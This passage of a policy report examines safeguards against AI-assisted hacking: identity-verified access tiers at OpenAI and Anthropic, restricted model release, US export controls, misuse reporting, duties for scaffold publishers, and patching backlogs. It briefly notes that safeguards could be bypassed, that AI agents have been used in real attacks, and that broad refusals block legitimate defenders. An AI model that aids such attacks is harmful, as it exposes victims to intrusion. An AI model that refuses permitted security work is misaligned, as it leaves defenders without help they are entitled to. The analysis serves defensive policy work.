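An identity check can provide some of the information that a session doesn't. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, along with $10 million in credits for defensive work. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported plans to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. By mid-2026 the programme had three levels. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 for tasks such as reviewing and repairing code, verified defenders had fewer requests blocked, and a smaller group could apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for authorised attacks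 such as penetration tests.

Anthropic has offered a similar arrangement since October 2026, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malware | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, developing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
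| Specialized | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give registration details and confirm that they protect their accounts, because a stolen account with fewer blocks would be valuable to a criminal. Extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities remain forbidden in every tier. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government.

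These checks are a bigger obstacle for a novice attacker than for a skilled one, who may already work for a security firm or be able to hack into one. The checks also burden honest people without an established record. An independent penetration tester can't join the Red Team tier as an individual. A small testing firm that lacks the usual accreditation must have existed for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show recent work for clients. A student learning the trade would struggle to qualify for any tier above the lowest.

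An established researcher may have little trouble getting approval. Anthropic's system blocked one researcher's defensive work in the morning, and the researcher had approval within three hours, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter. The newsletter suggests that early approvals went to people with public work tied to a known organisation.

Safeguards also burden established firms. By default, Anthropic keeps approved users' data to check for misuse, which may conflict with a tester's promise of secrecy to a client. A firm needs separate approval before using its access on a client's systems. Anthropic says it may also reject applicants because of the legal environment in which they operate, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. At both companies, approved users still have some requests refused.

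Axios observes that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. The companies would share the blame for an attack, so they have reason to be careful and little incentive to approve an unfamiliar applicant. Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it rejects or how often verified users break the rules, so there is no good way to tell whether the checks are too strict or too loose.

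### Restricting release

A developer can also withhold a model from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. In June it invited 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

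Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and the two versions of Firefox may not have had the same number of flaws, though that difference is unlikely to account for all of a tenfold increase.

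Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Less than three weeks later, it released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards. Anthropic may have made rapid progress, but the short interval gives reason for doubt. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so the public can now use that model except where Fable's safeguards block its answers. An attacker who got past those safeguards would have much of what restricted release was meant to withhold.

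Restricted release also leaves out many defenders. A local hospital may benefit when a large supplier repairs its products, but the hospital can't use the model to look for faults in its own setup. The restriction also delays wider access by only a few months, until open-weight models reach similar capability.

### What the US government did in June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*). The three agencies also had to set the score at which a model would count as a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for such models. Under the framework, developers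 would submit these models to federal agencies for review 30 days before release (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order explicitly states that it creates no licensing or permit requirement. The law and policy journal Just Security argues that the president could not have imposed one without existing legal authority or a new law.

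Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Citing national security, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, even those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that Anthropic responded by blocking everyone. The department dropped the controls on 30 June after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

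In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want this to "become the long-term default".

| Measure | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lifted on 30 June; Anthropic has since released newer versions of both |
| Voluntary framework | Reportedly complete since early August, but unpublished |

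The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The events of June support this criticism, because a developer that has seen the government withdraw a competitor's model will probably treat a request for early access as an instruction. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

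It is hard to say whether any of this made attacks less likely. The test is classified and the framework is secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the government identifies the right models. A 30-day review could give agencies time to warn defenders about a new ability, which would be useful even if the agencies never delayed a release. The case for the export controls is weaker. They took two models away from defenders as well as attackers for almost three weeks, and had no effect on open-weight models from China. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release but calls what the government created "arbitrary" and "post-hoc".

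China may restrict exports too. In October it proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and limits on tools that use AI to discover software flaws. AsiaOne reports that the draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is unclear how such rules would apply to a model that anyone can download.

### Reporting uplift and sharing records of misuse

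Regulators could choose safeguards better if they knew how much each model helps attackers. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models may provide. Such reports would show whether a new model mainly helps people who are already skilled or gives unskilled people abilities they lacked.

Trials are slow and expensive, and newer models can make the results out of date within months, as happened with RAND's. One compromise would be to require a trial only when cheaper tests of agents working alone show a large jump in performance. Maier suggests that other developers could also publish the comparison Moonshot made between training with and without security material.

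Aguirre and colleagues also want AI companies and security researchers to build a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI models to actual attacks. It might help in cases like the 14-company one, where the attacker used both Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic and OpenAI each had only part of the record, and the victims had none of it.

Anthropic already shares technical signs of attacks with partners in government and industry, and it contributed data to Verizon's annual report on breaches. But Guru and colleagues point out that the standard catalogue of attack techniques, MITRE ATT&CK, has no entries for the behaviour that set the most dangerous operation apart, such as an agent deciding its own next step. Anthropic is discussing changes with MITRE, which maintains the catalogue.

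A widely accessible database could also help attackers learn what companies can detect, and it might include innocent users whom a classifier had wrongly flagged. A private exchange between large companies would reduce both risks but exclude the small organisations that most need warnings.

### Duties for people who publish scaffolds

The US order's threshold applies to models, so a free scaffold such as Cairn seems to fall outside it. Lawmakers could hold publishers responsible for how people use their scaffolds, for instance by requiring them to check users' identities, act on reports of misuse or pay for foreseeable harm.

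AI companies already impose some duties of this kind by contract. OpenAI forbids approved security users to resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Anthropic requires separate approval for each security service or product, and does not yet accept applications for products whose customers can give the model their own instructions. A company that builds a scaffold on these restricted models therefore has to control who uses the scaffold. Someone who posts a scaffold online for use with an open-weight model is not bound by such a contract.

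Legal duties would be hard to apply to simple scaffolds, because these can be very short and models can write them. Identity checks would be impractical for the volunteers who maintain many free tools. If a publisher withdrew a tool, copies would remain in circulation. Penetration testers also use public attack tools, so a broad rule would hinder defenders much as broad refusals do.

A narrower duty is easier to defend. A company that runs an attack scaffold as an online service could reasonably be required to monitor its customers and cut off those who misuse it, since it can do both. Publishers of specialist scaffolds that greatly improve weaker models, like the one in Booz Allen's test, could give defenders access first. Anthropic has done something similar with the scaffold that it and its partners used with Mythos Preview to find flaws. It offers the scaffold on request to qualifying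 customers' security teams. Its partner Cisco published a specification that anyone can use to build a system like Cisco's. This also helps defenders, but it doesn't limit access to people who have been checked.

### Repairing the systems under attack

Repairing a flaw protects against every attacker who would have used it, whichever model or scaffold they have. It is the only safeguard here that works equally well against attackers using open-weight models. It also doesn't require judging who is asking. The burden falls on the people who write, test and install the repairs.

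Anthropic's search of more than 1,000 open-source projects shows how quickly that work can pile up. These are its counts of serious flaws in May 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Valid | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

(The reported flaws include some that Anthropic passed on without assessment, at the maintainers' request.)

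Maintainers had fixed only 14 per cent of the reported flaws, though many reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced fixes. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster, using Claude Opus 4.7 through Anthropic's security product to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

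Critics doubt how much Project Glasswing has achieved. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that maintainers had repaired almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. Withholding details makes it harder for attackers to use flaws that are still open to attack, but it leaves outsiders dependent on Anthropic's word. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 repaired findings across 113 projects after five months. Because Anthropic had listed more findings as withdrawn or duplicate than as repaired, VulnCheck questions Anthropic's claim that 91.4 per cent were valid. Duplicates weaken that objection, because a flaw that somebody else has already reported is still a real flaw.

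Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits pay for AI use, so they will help most if models can write and test repairs as well as find flaws. They will help a maintainer less if he or she has no time to review the results.

On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency repairs for two critical flaws reported by researchers who had audited the programming language with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. An estimated 70 per cent of websites use PHP. The researchers found the flaws before any known attack, which is what supporters of AI-assisted defence hope for.

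But word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before website owners could install the repairs. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* recounts. By 26 October, some attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation. Five days is too short to show that the repairs prevented serious harm, and nobody knows whether criminals would have found the flaws without the audits.

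Attackers can learn from a published patch, so how well it protects users depends on how fast they install it. In this invented example, a fixed share of the unpatched websites installs the patch each day. The table shows how many are still exposed when the first working attack appears.

| Time for half the remaining sites to install the repair | Attack appears after 20 days | Attack appears after 2 days |
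|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 14% | 82% |
| 2 days | 0.1% | 50% |

If agents cut the time needed to develop a working attack from 20 days to 2, websites that used to be fairly safe become exposed. Even sites that start installing security updates more than three times as fast remain less safe than before. Automatic updates would help, but a faulty one could take thousands of sites offline at once, so many organisations test updates before installing them.

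For organisations that can't act that fast, Anthropic recommends measures that don't depend on any single fix, such as safer default settings, logins that require more than a password, and detailed logs of network activity. None of this advice is new, but cheap agents have made ignoring it much riskier for small organisations.
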